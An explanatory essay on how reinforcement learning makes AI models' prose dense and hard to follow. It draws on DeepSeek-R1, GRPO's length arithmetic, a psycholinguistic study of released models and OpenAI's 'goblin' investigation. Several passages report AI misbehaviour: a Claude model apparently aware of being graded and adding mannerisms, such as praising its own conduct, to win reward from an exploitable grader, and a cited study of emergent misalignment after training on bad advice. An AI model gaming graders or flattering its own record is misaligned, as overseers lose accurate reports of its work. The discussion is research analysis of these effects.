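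### What happens over many rounds

If the reference model stays the same, 34% is the end point in this example, however long training lasts. But developers sometimes replace the reference with the latest version of the model being trained. DeepSeekMath's algorithm does this at the start of every iteration. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek did it every 400 steps in a run of 10,400. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a model can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

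After a reset, the penalty holds the model near its new style instead of its old one. Suppose the developers reset the reference after each round, and terse answers to fresh problems again pass 60% of the time and plain answers 50%. Each round then multiplies the odds of a terse answer by 1.2. Terse answers make up more than half of all answers after five rounds and about 73% after ten.

The assumption about pass rates is the weakest part of this calculation. A model that has learnt to solve nearly all its training problems should do better on new ones too, and the gap in pass rates between the styles may close. If the pass rates rose to 95% and 94%, each round would multiply the odds by only about 1.01. Terseness might also stop helping once the model's notes became too short for it to use. The calculation also assumes that each round reaches the best possible policy. Real training usually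 stops earlier, so the odds would rise more slowly.

In another respect, the calculation may understate the change. It assumes that training can make each passing answer more probable without affecting failing answers written in the same style. In practice, changing a model's general style may be much easier than teaching it which patches are right. In the extreme case, training can change only how often the model writes tersely. The formula then applies to the styles' average rewards, which differ by 0.1, and multiplies the odds of a terse answer by exp(0.1/β). After a single round, the terse share reaches 54% if β is 0.1 and exceeds 99.9% if β is 0.01.

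*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the formula to whole strategies in this way, and concludes that the best strategy takes nearly all the probability once its reward exceeds the others' by much more than β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a model cannot represent the ideal mixture of passing answers, the usual form of the KL penalty leads it to concentrate on the outputs most likely to pass instead of covering the full range. Real models presumably fall somewhere between the two cases, so a ten-point difference in pass rates could affect style slightly or very strongly.

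Small experiments support the idea that RL can pick out one way of answering. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer data. RL then amplified one kind of output from the mixture and suppressed the others. Because the researchers controlled the pretraining data, they could trace the amplified outputs back to it, which outsiders cannot do for commercial models. But commercial models are far larger and go through many more stages of training, so RL may not narrow their outputs as sharply.

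### Why developers often drop the penalty

In much open research on RL with automatic checks, β is zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller justification for dropping the penalty. When a reward model scores the answers, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. A program that checks mathematical answers stays accurate however far the policy moves, so the penalty is not needed for that purpose. Dropping it also saves the memory and computing power needed to run the reference model.

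This is a good argument about correctness but not about prose, because even an accurate test doesn't check the explanation. If the developers remove the penalty without adding a reward for writing, nothing in the objective favours the old style over any other, as long as the code passes.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that keeping the penalty can limit improvements in reward, and proposes penalising only changes in the distribution of correct answers. This would let the model abandon failing answers freely while discouraging changes in how it writes successful ones. The paper also cautions that a fall in variety is not always a loss, because a model that gives fewer wrong answers will vary less even if its correct answers are as varied as before.

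*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about penalties in general. It argues that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards a narrower range of outputs, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. If so, a penalty of conventional strength might not preserve the model's prose.

### How GRPO's arithmetic affects length

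GRPO, as DeepSeekMath defines it, also affects style by weighting tokens according to rollout length. After assigning the advantage to every token, the trainer divides each rollout's contribution by the number of tokens in it. With an advantage of +1, each token therefore gets a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token rollout and 0.0025 in a 400-token rollout.

Liu and colleagues show that this biases training towards short correct answers and long wrong ones. A correct answer gets a stronger push per token when it is short, and a wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token when it is long.

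This creates an exception to the earlier point about closing messages. Suppose a correct patch takes 200 tokens and the model can follow it with a message of either 20 or 200 tokens. Both rollouts get the same reward, but each token in the shorter one gets about 1.8 times the weight (1/220 compared with 1/400). Training therefore steadily favors the short message after a successful patch. This preference for brevity is unintended, unlike the length penalties that some developers add.

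To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on questions from the MATH training set. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared ordinary GRPO with their modified version, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers considerably shorter on five mathematics benchmarks.

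*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. This suggests that the way training treats incorrect answers causes much of the extra length.

The bias therefore doesn't explain terse prose in general well, since its most visible effect in these experiments was longer output. The experiments also measured whole answers, which are mostly mathematical working, rather than the explanations that users complain about. The bias could still shorten a note that follows successful code, as the arithmetic suggests, but neither experiment tested this.

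It is also unclear which commercial models the bias affects, if any. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older RL algorithm, even though the published formula for PPO doesn't contain it. *Reasoning Curriculum* used a variant of GRPO that averages over all the tokens in a group, so a token's weight doesn't depend on the length of its own answer. The GRPO equation in the R1 paper omits the division by answer length that appears in the DeepSeekMath paper. Two companies could both say they use GRPO and still train their models with different pressures on length.

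### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-documented case of a model that learnt from correctness rewards and wrote badly. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, without first training it on example answers. The reward had two equally weighted parts. One checked whether the answer was correct, for instance by running code against test cases. The other checked the format, chiefly whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Neither part assessed how well the text read.

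DeepSeek rewarded accuracy, and training raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But DeepSeek reports that the model's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. The summary after the reasoning gave only the final answer. The company also says that the narrow focus on reasoning tasks limited the model's performance in writing and in answering general questions.

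The training setup left a lot of room for drift. The KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model, had a β of only 0.001, compared with 0.04 for DeepSeekMath's model, and DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with checking one's work, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek did not reward these words directly. They probably spread because rechecking led to more correct answers, so RL reinforced the words that accompanied it.

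R1-Zero's mixing of languages is harder to interpret. DeepSeek's base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text and had not gone through the supervised stage that teaches a consistent way of answering. R1-Zero might therefore have been hard to read because RL left the base model's habits in place rather than because it made them worse. The complaints about readability also concern its reasoning more than prose meant for a reader, and DeepSeek gives no readability scores.

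A separate DeepSeek experiment addresses part of this uncertainty. It applied RL to a model with 7 billion parameters that had already learnt from readable examples, with and without a reward for consistent language. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without that reward, but remained stable with it. In this case, RL did make the text worse from a better starting point. The comparison comes close to the direct test of whether correctness rewards change a model's writing, but it measures only whether the words belong to one language.

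The new reward was the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language, and DeepSeek added it to the rest of the score. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek still used the reward in training R1 because people found the result more readable.

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain how such a small reward can work. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct, but half are entirely in English and half are 90% English. Correctness alone would give every answer an advantage of zero. The language reward makes the scores differ by 0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, as large as in a group where half the answers pass and half fail. Even a small reward for style can therefore determine the update on problems the model has mastered, though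 correctness still has much more influence on problems it sometimes fails.

This reward fixed only the language of the words, which was all it measured. Reasoning made up of undefined English abbreviations would get full marks, so a reward like this wouldn't address most of users' complaints about Claude and GPT-5.2. Developers who want clear explanations would have to add a reward for clarity, which is much harder to define than the language of a word.

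R1's development also provides some evidence against a large general effect on prose. DeepSeek tested R1 before and after its first RL stage, which focused on reasoning and included the language reward. R1's score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another AI model chooses between pairs of answers to everyday requests, but fell from 77.0 to 73.2 on the similar ArenaHard benchmark. DeepSeek concluded that this kind of RL had little effect on scores on user-preference benchmarks. If correctness rewards had badly damaged R1's answers, both scores should have fallen sharply. However, a smaller decline in the prose could have gone unnoticed because the judge was also comparing how accurate and helpful the answers were.

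## Why prose becomes dense and hard to follow

Rewarding a model for passing tests lets its writing style drift, but doesn't explain why its prose becomes dense. Something else must favour saying more in fewer words. It could be a penalty for length, a long working session in which the model rereads its own notes, or training in which another model reads or grades the answer.

Suppose a coding agent has spent two hours on the leap-year bug and ends with this message:

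> Renewal date shim eats 29 Feb → late notices. Gated it behind the leap guard parse() uses. B2 stays red until the backfill lands.

The owner of the software would probably prefer this one:

> Customers who joined on 29 February were getting their renewal notices a day late because an old piece of code that calculates the dates ignored leap years. I made it use the leap-year check that the rest of the program uses. One test, B2, will keep failing until somebody corrects the wrong dates already in the database.

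The dense message has 23 words and the plain one has 59. A reader who had followed the whole session would get much the same facts from either. Some other readers could decode part of the dense message, because programmers call a small piece of connecting code a "shim" and a failing test "red". But each of them would still have to find out which notices were late and what B2 is.

### Grammar that slows readers down

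In October 2026 the psycholinguists Clark, Martin and Mahowald published *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, which counts features that earlier research linked to slower or harder reading. The examples below are invented, except "calendar it", which Claude Fable 5 wrote in one of the study's chats.

| Feature | Example | Easier wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequence | the test stays red | the test still fails |
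| Long dependency | The check the team added after last year's outage failed. | The check failed. The team had added it after last year's outage. |
| Stacked nouns | renewal date shim failure | a failure in the code that works out renewal dates |
| Object relative clause without "that" | the guard the parser uses | the guard that the parser uses |
| Verb made from a noun | calendar it | put it in your calendar |
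| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | The shim eats 29 February. | The shim leaves out 29 February. |

People read predictable words faster, so an unfamiliar pair of words takes longer to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald counted pairs that never occurred in a reference collection of human text. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a simple statistical model of that text is worse at predicting each word from the two before it.

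A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. In the table's example, the reader has to keep "check" in mind until "failed" appears eight words later. Longer sentences can contain longer dependencies, so the researchers adjusted for sentence length.

A stack of three or more nouns doesn't show how the nouns group. "Renewal date shim" could mean a date shim for renewals or a shim for renewal dates. An object relative clause puts the object before the subject and verb, which is an unusual order in English, and without "that", nothing marks where the clause starts. Readers of "calendar it" may first take "calendar" for a noun and then have to reinterpret it. Readers also use whether a subject is alive to predict how a sentence will continue, and "the shim eats" goes against that prediction.

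Most of these constructions save words, so the researchers expected pressure for brevity to produce them. Long dependencies are harder to explain this way, because separating a subject from its verb doesn't shorten the sentence.

The counts show a tendency, but not which sentences are hard to follow. For instance, the study's examples of verbs made from nouns include "mirrors" and "cushions", which few readers would find difficult. Software found the constructions, and the final selection for the last two in the table came from an automatic classifier.

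### What Clark, Martin and Mahowald found in released models

The researchers collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, the three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), and the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models: two versions of Llama 3.1 8B (base and instruction-tuned) and three versions of Olmo 3 7B.

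Twelve of the models each held ten chats on everyday topics, such as renting a home or getting a first dog, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the user. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five real Python projects. Sonnet 4.6 played the project's owner and was told to ask, among other things, for explanations in plain terms. All 14 models also wrote essays, 980 in total, on seven school assignments. For the chats and coding sessions, the researchers analysed only the last text a model wrote before handing back to the user. They left out its reasoning and anything it wrote between commands, so the results are about prose meant for a reader.

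All nine larger models used rare word sequences more often than human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs normally used for living things. In chat, most of them also put more distance between grammatically linked words, stacked more nouns together and used more object relative clauses without "that".

The human texts are not ideal matches, though. Chat was compared with film and television subtitles, which seldom cover subjects like brokerage accounts, and this could explain some of the extra noun stacks. The results for rare sequences and inanimate subjects come from the essays alone, where the comparison was 2,934 highly rated essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. An adult columnist might also use inanimate subjects, as in "the policy promises", more often than these pupils do.

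Round-trip translation partly avoids this problem. A translation model turned each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps the meaning roughly the same but changes the wording. For example, "The guard the parser uses" might return as "the guard that the parser uses". If a construction is common in the original and rarer after the round trip, the model that wrote the original could have said the same thing another way.

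In all three settings, nearly all the larger models used rare word pairs more often than the retranslated versions of their own sentences did, and their text had higher perplexity. The same was largely true of verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that". But the models used object relative clauses with "that" less often than the retranslations did. This is good evidence that the models tend to leave out optional words, because a general tendency towards complicated grammar would have made both kinds of clause more common.

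Translation software favours common wording, so it would probably make any text plainer, including text by people. But among the small models, text from both Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little or not at all on the measures of rare sequences, which suggests that translation alone doesn't produce the large changes seen in the frontier models.

The study presents most of the differences as charts. The overall scale for the round trip is in standard deviations across models, which shows which models changed most but not how much time or understanding a reader would lose. The samples are small, with ten chats and five coding sessions per model, and the researchers did not adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

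The differences were generally smaller in essays than in chat and coding, and some disappeared. Dependencies were not longer in the essays than in the retranslations, and the number of stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. The researchers suggest that density builds up over a long exchange, whereas an essay answers a single request. School essays are also a plainer genre, which may help explain the smaller differences.

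### Olmo Think and Opus 5.5

The Olmo models are the closest the study comes to comparing training methods. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 7B as a base model, an instruction-tuned model called Instruct and a reasoning model called Think, all with 7 billion parameters. Round-trip translation changed the measures of rare sequences least for the base model, more for Instruct and most for Think. The changes for Think were as large as those for the frontier models, so size alone can't explain dense prose.

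The result is consistent with the theory that training on mathematics and code makes prose denser, but it doesn't separate the effect of RL on checkable answers from the other parts of making a reasoning model. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, comes close to concluding that this training caused the density, reporting that the effect grows with the kind of training that improves coding and mathematical ability. But Think and Instruct differed in more than their rewards. Think also learnt from different examples, including long passages of reasoning, and a technical fault meant that it ran under a different system prompt from the other models. The result also comes from only one model family.

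Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons on features linked to reading difficulty, and in eight of these the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The comparisons are not independent, because one sentence can contain several features, but a gap this consistent is unlikely to be luck. The gap is stronger evidence than the fall in em dashes that Anthropic made the prose easier to read, because it covers grammar and word choice rather than punctuation. It also shows that a company can reduce these features from one model to the next without giving up progress in coding.

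### Charging for length

Developers have practical reasons to want fewer tokens. Output takes time and computing power, and a model's input can hold only a limited amount of text. Customers also pay for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, five times the price of input.

A length penalty encourages shorter output by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each token. Suppose both versions of the leap-year message follow a patch that passes its tests, and the plain version is 40 tokens longer. They score the same if the reward depends only on the tests, but with a penalty of 0.001 per token, the dense version scores 0.04 higher. The penalty favors the shorter message whatever the bug, so its effect builds up instead of cancelling out as chance differences do.

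At Fable 5.2's price, those 40 tokens would cost a customer 0.16 cents. A session that produced half a million tokens would cost $20, so nearly all the savings would come from shorter reasoning. But a length penalty on the whole session also applies to the closing message, where brevity saves almost no money and hurts the reader most.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald tested the effect of such a penalty on a small scale. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. In one, the event was "mail", the agent was "he", the recipient was "the kids" and the thing mailed was "a book". "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct, but the first is one token shorter. Other items let the model choose whether to include "that", as in "the book (that) the professor wrote" and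 "knew (that) the answer was wrong".

The reward was 1 for a correct, properly formatted sentence and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty λ for each token. The researchers tried λ at 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with and without a KL penalty (β = 0.04), and ran each combination from three random starting points. That made 24 runs of 500 training steps each.

With neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the model had no stable preference and ended up using the shorter wording anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the starting point. This shows how a correctness reward leaves style to chance. Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made every run almost always prefer the shorter wording, and the model left out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time. People vary more, and tend to keep "that" when what follows is hard to predict. With the KL penalty, the preference for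 short wording still rose with the length penalty λ, but more gradually.

The researchers' formula shows why. If two wordings earn the same task reward and one is Δ tokens shorter, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the shorter one by

exp(λΔ/β)

For a single token with β at 0.04, the three penalties multiply the odds of choosing the short wording by about 1.3, 2.1 and 12. A model that initially chose the short wording half the time would then choose it 56%, 68% or 92% of the time, depending on the penalty. As β approaches zero, these factors grow without bound, and only the length of training limits the change.

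The habit also affected some wording that the model had not practised. The model became more likely to leave out "that" in sentences such as "was sure (that) the door was locked". Of four less closely related choices, only one shifted. Without the KL penalty, the model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". It didn't become more likely to shorten "in order to" to "to", or to replace a passive with a shorter active sentence. It already nearly always chose "all the cookies" over "all of the cookies".

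### How far the small experiment reaches

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even though nobody asked for compressed language. It is limited evidence about Claude or GPT, because the model was tiny and wrote single sentences, with no code. It also directly tested only one feature from the study's survey of released models, the object relative clause without "that". It did not test verbs made from nouns or stacks of three nouns. Shorter grammatical forms also aren't always harder to read. Leaving out "that" usually causes no difficulty, and many readers would find "He mailed the kids a book" more natural than "He mailed a book to the kids".

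Neither half of the study involved readers. The researchers infer how hard the text is to read from earlier research, much of which used sentences written for experiments. Readers might cope easily with the extra noun stacks, or get used to them. Finding out would require a test in which people read the models' answers.

The task may also understate a penalty's effect on longer writing. A sentence counted as correct only if it contained every phrase in the description word for word. The model could therefore drop "that", but it could not abbreviate a name, invent a label or leave out background, which are the habits users complain about most.

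According to the formula, training should favor such omissions much more strongly than dropping an optional word, because they save more tokens. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a hundredth of the smallest in the experiment, and a β of 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, leaving out one optional token multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by only about 1.1. Leaving out a 100-token explanation of what went wrong multiplies them by about 22,000. These figures assume that the explanation doesn't affect the test results and that training reaches the best possible policy, which it rarely does. But the difference is so large that missing context should appear well before missing "that"s.

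GRPO can also make a length penalty push harder towards brevity than its size suggests, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. When every answer in a group is correct, this division turns even tiny differences in length into full-sized advantages. Clark, Martin and Mahowald turned off the division to control the penalty's strength.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their reward formulas, so outsiders can't tell how much either company penalises length in coding runs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, warns that the model can elaborate beyond what a task needs, for instance by surveying options it won't pursue or explaining root causes at length. Its answers can therefore be too long as well as too dense, which fits poorly with a simple length penalty. A penalty on every token should have discouraged the extra detail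 too, unless some other reward favoured it.

### Long sessions and the model's own notes

A coding agent's notes, commands and results stay in its input until the session ends or something removes them. If the agent writes early on that "the function that works out renewal dates ignores leap years", it can later write "the shim bug", because it can still read the full description. Short labels save space and work well for the model. By the end, the input may contain "the shim bug" forty times and the description once. The label is then likely to appear in the closing message, whose reader never saw the description.

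RL can strengthen the habit if terse notes help the model finish more tasks, even if it never rewards terse closing messages.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them describes the model's thinking text, the reasoning notes it writes before an answer, as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The text is often full of jargon or written like a telegram, and on rare occasions it is almost completely illegible.

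The worst examples came from training transcripts. Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand of them, and found illegible reasoning in a few RL tasks with long rollouts. Near the end of training, in most card-puzzle episodes with long reasoning, the model began in ordinary language and drifted into invented jargon. The published extract is almost entirely card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skull emojis, with a German curse in the middle.

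The model typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person, so it could still write differently for different purposes, at least roughly. This suggests that RL had not simply destroyed its ability to write plainly.

The model's thinking was still hard to read after training. In about 2,900 simulated sessions with the finished model, a Claude model acting as judge scored its thinking as clearly less legible than that of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. If language models can read dense text more easily than people can, the scores could understate how hard the thinking would be for a person to follow.

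The visible writing also got worse, though apparently by less. People who tried the model before release said its writing was dense and hard to follow in places, and that it explained less of its ongoing work unprompted. Anthropic says some of their feedback did not match its own measurements, and it gives no separate score for how legible the answers were.

In the prompting guide, Anthropic warns more specifically that after many tool calls or with a large amount of working context, Fable 5 can produce text containing "dense arrow-chain shorthand", deep implementation detail and "references to thinking the user never saw". Those references are hard to explain unless they carried over from the reasoning. The guide suggests telling the model that shorthand is fine between tool calls, but that the final summary should not use vocabulary it built up while working unless it introduces each term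 again.

Dense prose appears in both the private reasoning and the visible answer. The most extreme cases are in the reasoning, and visible answers are worst after long sessions. Users of Fable 5 see only a summary of its reasoning, so their complaints about dense prose can't be about the raw reasoning.

If working notes are the main source of dense prose, a model's writing should become denser as a session goes on, and the same model should write more plainly when it answers a single question. The smaller effects in the study's essays fit this prediction. A model trained with a heavy length penalty should instead write densely from its first reply. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing early and late replies within the same conversations, which would hold the model and the topic roughly constant.

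### When the reader or grader is another model

Training can also reward density because the reader is a language model. Kernion gave this as the main reason Claude's writing declined. The explanation depends on models tolerating density better than people do, and there is some independent evidence that they do. A model can consult any part of a long input, whereas people quickly forget the exact wording of what they have read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald cite studies in which larger language models predicted human reading times worse than smaller ones did, and in which limiting a model's memory improved its predictions. Text that is difficult for a person may therefore not be very difficult for a capable model.

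One way a model reader can influence training is by having to use the text. If a second agent can work from a terse note because it can open the files itself, defining a term in the note adds nothing to the reward.

Developers use model graders where no test exists, for example to judge whether a closing message is accurate and complete. Suppose the grader has a checklist: does the message give the cause, the fix and any remaining problem? "B2 stays red until the backfill lands" earns the mark for the remaining problem as easily as a plainer sentence would, because the grader can look up B2 in the transcript. If the checklist is long, the model being trained can score higher by packing in more points, each in as few words as possible. This could produce answers that are both too long and too dense, which is roughly what Anthropic describes in Fable 5. This explanation is a conjecture, since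 Anthropic hasn't published its checklists.

The system card contains evidence that model graders affect how Claude presents its coding work. Some of Anthropic's coding tasks used a model to judge and reward Claude's behaviour. In the tasks where this grader was easiest to exploit, Claude's internal activity often indicated that it was being graded, though it rarely mentioned this in its text. Anthropic looked at three habits in Claude's messages: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions.

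The researchers then weakened the internal activity associated with grading. All three habits became less common and the model's reward for behaviour fell, but the content of its solutions stayed mostly the same. So the graders had apparently been rewarding mannerisms, which Anthropic describes as not obviously desirable.

Anthropic ran this experiment on a different version of the model from the one it released, and it did not measure density. All three habits add words rather than remove them. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that a model grader in coding tasks rewards a way of writing that nobody especially wanted, but not the claim that graders made Claude's prose dense. Anthropic also found little sign of grader awareness in transcripts of its staff's everyday use. Habits that depend on that awareness should be weaker in everyday use, but the pilot users ran into dense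 writing during real work.

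## How a habit learnt in one setting spreads to others

Practice on code could make a model's notes about code terse, but it can explain why the model's emails get worse too only if the habit spreads. It can spread because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of writing, and because developers reuse one model's output as training examples for the next. OpenAI found signs of both causes in 2026, when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins.

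### One network for code and emails

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them, arranged in layers. The model uses the same layers to write a note about a bug and a letter to a landlord. If an update on coding rollouts makes clipped sentences more likely, some of the parameters it changes will probably affect the letter's sentences too.

Training on coding prompts can teach a model to write tersely about everything or only about code. Both habits produce the same answers to coding prompts and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the narrower one.

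Suppose the log-odds of a terse answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a plain one) are the sum of two numbers. One, g, is a general tendency that applies to every prompt. The other depends on the task, and is c for code and e for emails:

log-odds for code = g + c

log-odds for emails = g + e

Suppose a model's tendency to be terse is the sum of a general part, which affects all its answers, and a part specific to each setting, such as code or emails. Training on code can change the general part and the code part, but not the email part. The first two have the same effect on coding answers, so a simple gradient update changes them by the same amount, and half of the shift on code carries over to emails. If the model starts out terse 30% of the time in both settings and training raises this to 70% for code, it will reach 50% for emails without any training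 on emails.

The share is one half only because the model was given one general number and one specific number. A real network has many of each, so the true share could be from almost nothing to almost everything. If the developers also reward plain emails during the same run, e can fall and cancel the spread.

RL seems able to strengthen general traits quite easily. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models began to give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. The researchers suspect that training strengthened a trait the model already represented internally, because a score carries much less information than an example answer.

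They looked for such a trait in GPT-4o, which they had trained on examples of bad advice. One pattern of internal activity, which they called the "toxic persona", had a particularly strong effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the versions trained on bad advice made them behave better.

A terse style might spread in a similar way. A base model was presumably trained on many notes that engineers wrote for close colleagues, so it can already write like an insider. Coding RL could make that style more common in all the model's writing without teaching it anything new. However, Wang and colleagues studied bad advice, and prose style may depend on many more internal features than bad advice does.

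### Why sparse updates don't contain the change

RL often leaves most of a model's parameters unchanged, but this doesn't necessarily protect its other writing. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters stayed effectively the same, with 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test designed for the models' number format and found a wider range for RL, from 36% to 92%, and typically 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT.

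Even when RL changes only a small share of a large model's parameters, that can be a lot of parameters. In one model with 7 billion, 77% stayed the same, so about 1.6 billion changed. The changes also weren't confined to a part of the network used only for mathematics or code. Mukherjee and colleagues looked closely at two models and found similarly sparse changes in nearly every layer and every kind of weight matrix. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) instead found most of the changes in the middle layers, but a model also uses those layers when it writes an email.

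A weight matrix is a table of parameters that turns one list of numbers into another. If W is the matrix before RL and ΔW is the change, an input x that used to produce Wx now produces Wx + ΔWx. The output stays the same only if ΔWx is zero. The rank of ΔW is the number of independent input directions it affects. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average rank was more than 99% of the maximum in the four models they measured, so RL left almost no direction completely unaffected.

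An update can have full rank even when it is extremely sparse. If only the 1,000 diagonal entries of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix change, that is 0.1% of its entries, but every input except a list of zeros now gives a different result. Sparsity measures how many parameters changed, not which prompts depend on them. Rank doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the change in the result for an email could be too small to alter a word.

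Much of the sparsity seems to come from rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of parameters had a non-zero gradient at each RL step, so training was pushing nearly all of them up or down. But models usually compute in BF16, a number format that cannot register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a parameter's value. For a parameter of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, while a typical RL step changes it by about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of each parameter in which small changes add up, so the rounded value might change only after about a dozen steps in the same direction.

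Mukherjee and colleagues put more emphasis on RL training a model on text close to what it already writes, which requires smaller changes to its parameters. Both explanations can be true, because rounding hides small changes most easily. Neither implies that training on coding tasks affects only a part of the network devoted to coding.

Different training data also tend to change some of the same parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model separately on general preference data and on answers to maths problems. Of the parameters that changed with the maths data, 67.1% also changed with the preference data, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Two runs can still push a shared parameter in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* compared the updates of two RL models layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal, meaning the overall direction of one was almost unrelated to that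 of the other.

Small updates may help a model keep abilities that RL doesn't train. But to find out whether a habit has spread, someone has to read what the model writes in the other setting, because counting the changed parameters isn't enough. OpenAI checked its models' mentions of goblins this way.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and included the words "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen them a few times in its answers. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

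The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they clustered in one place. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt that asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rates:

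(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Responses written with the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. Part of this gap probably came from the system prompt, which told the model to use language playfully. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask about fantasy games more often. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that training caused the model to mention goblins more.

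OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the explanation that goblins merely appeared in easier tasks or in tasks about folklore. RL methods such as GRPO also compare rollouts on the same prompt, so such a difference in reward would affect the update. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creatures, and it doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured them. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the reward could have favoured playfulness in general and made goblins more common as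 a side effect.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but not why users without that personality saw them too. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit had spread anyway, it tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the personality training.

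The near-equal rises suggest that almost all of the shift was in the general tendency, g, and very little was specific to the Nerdy prompt. For a rare word, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies its frequency by a fixed factor. If half of the shift carried over, as in the earlier example, a fourfold rise under the Nerdy prompt would come with only a twofold rise elsewhere.

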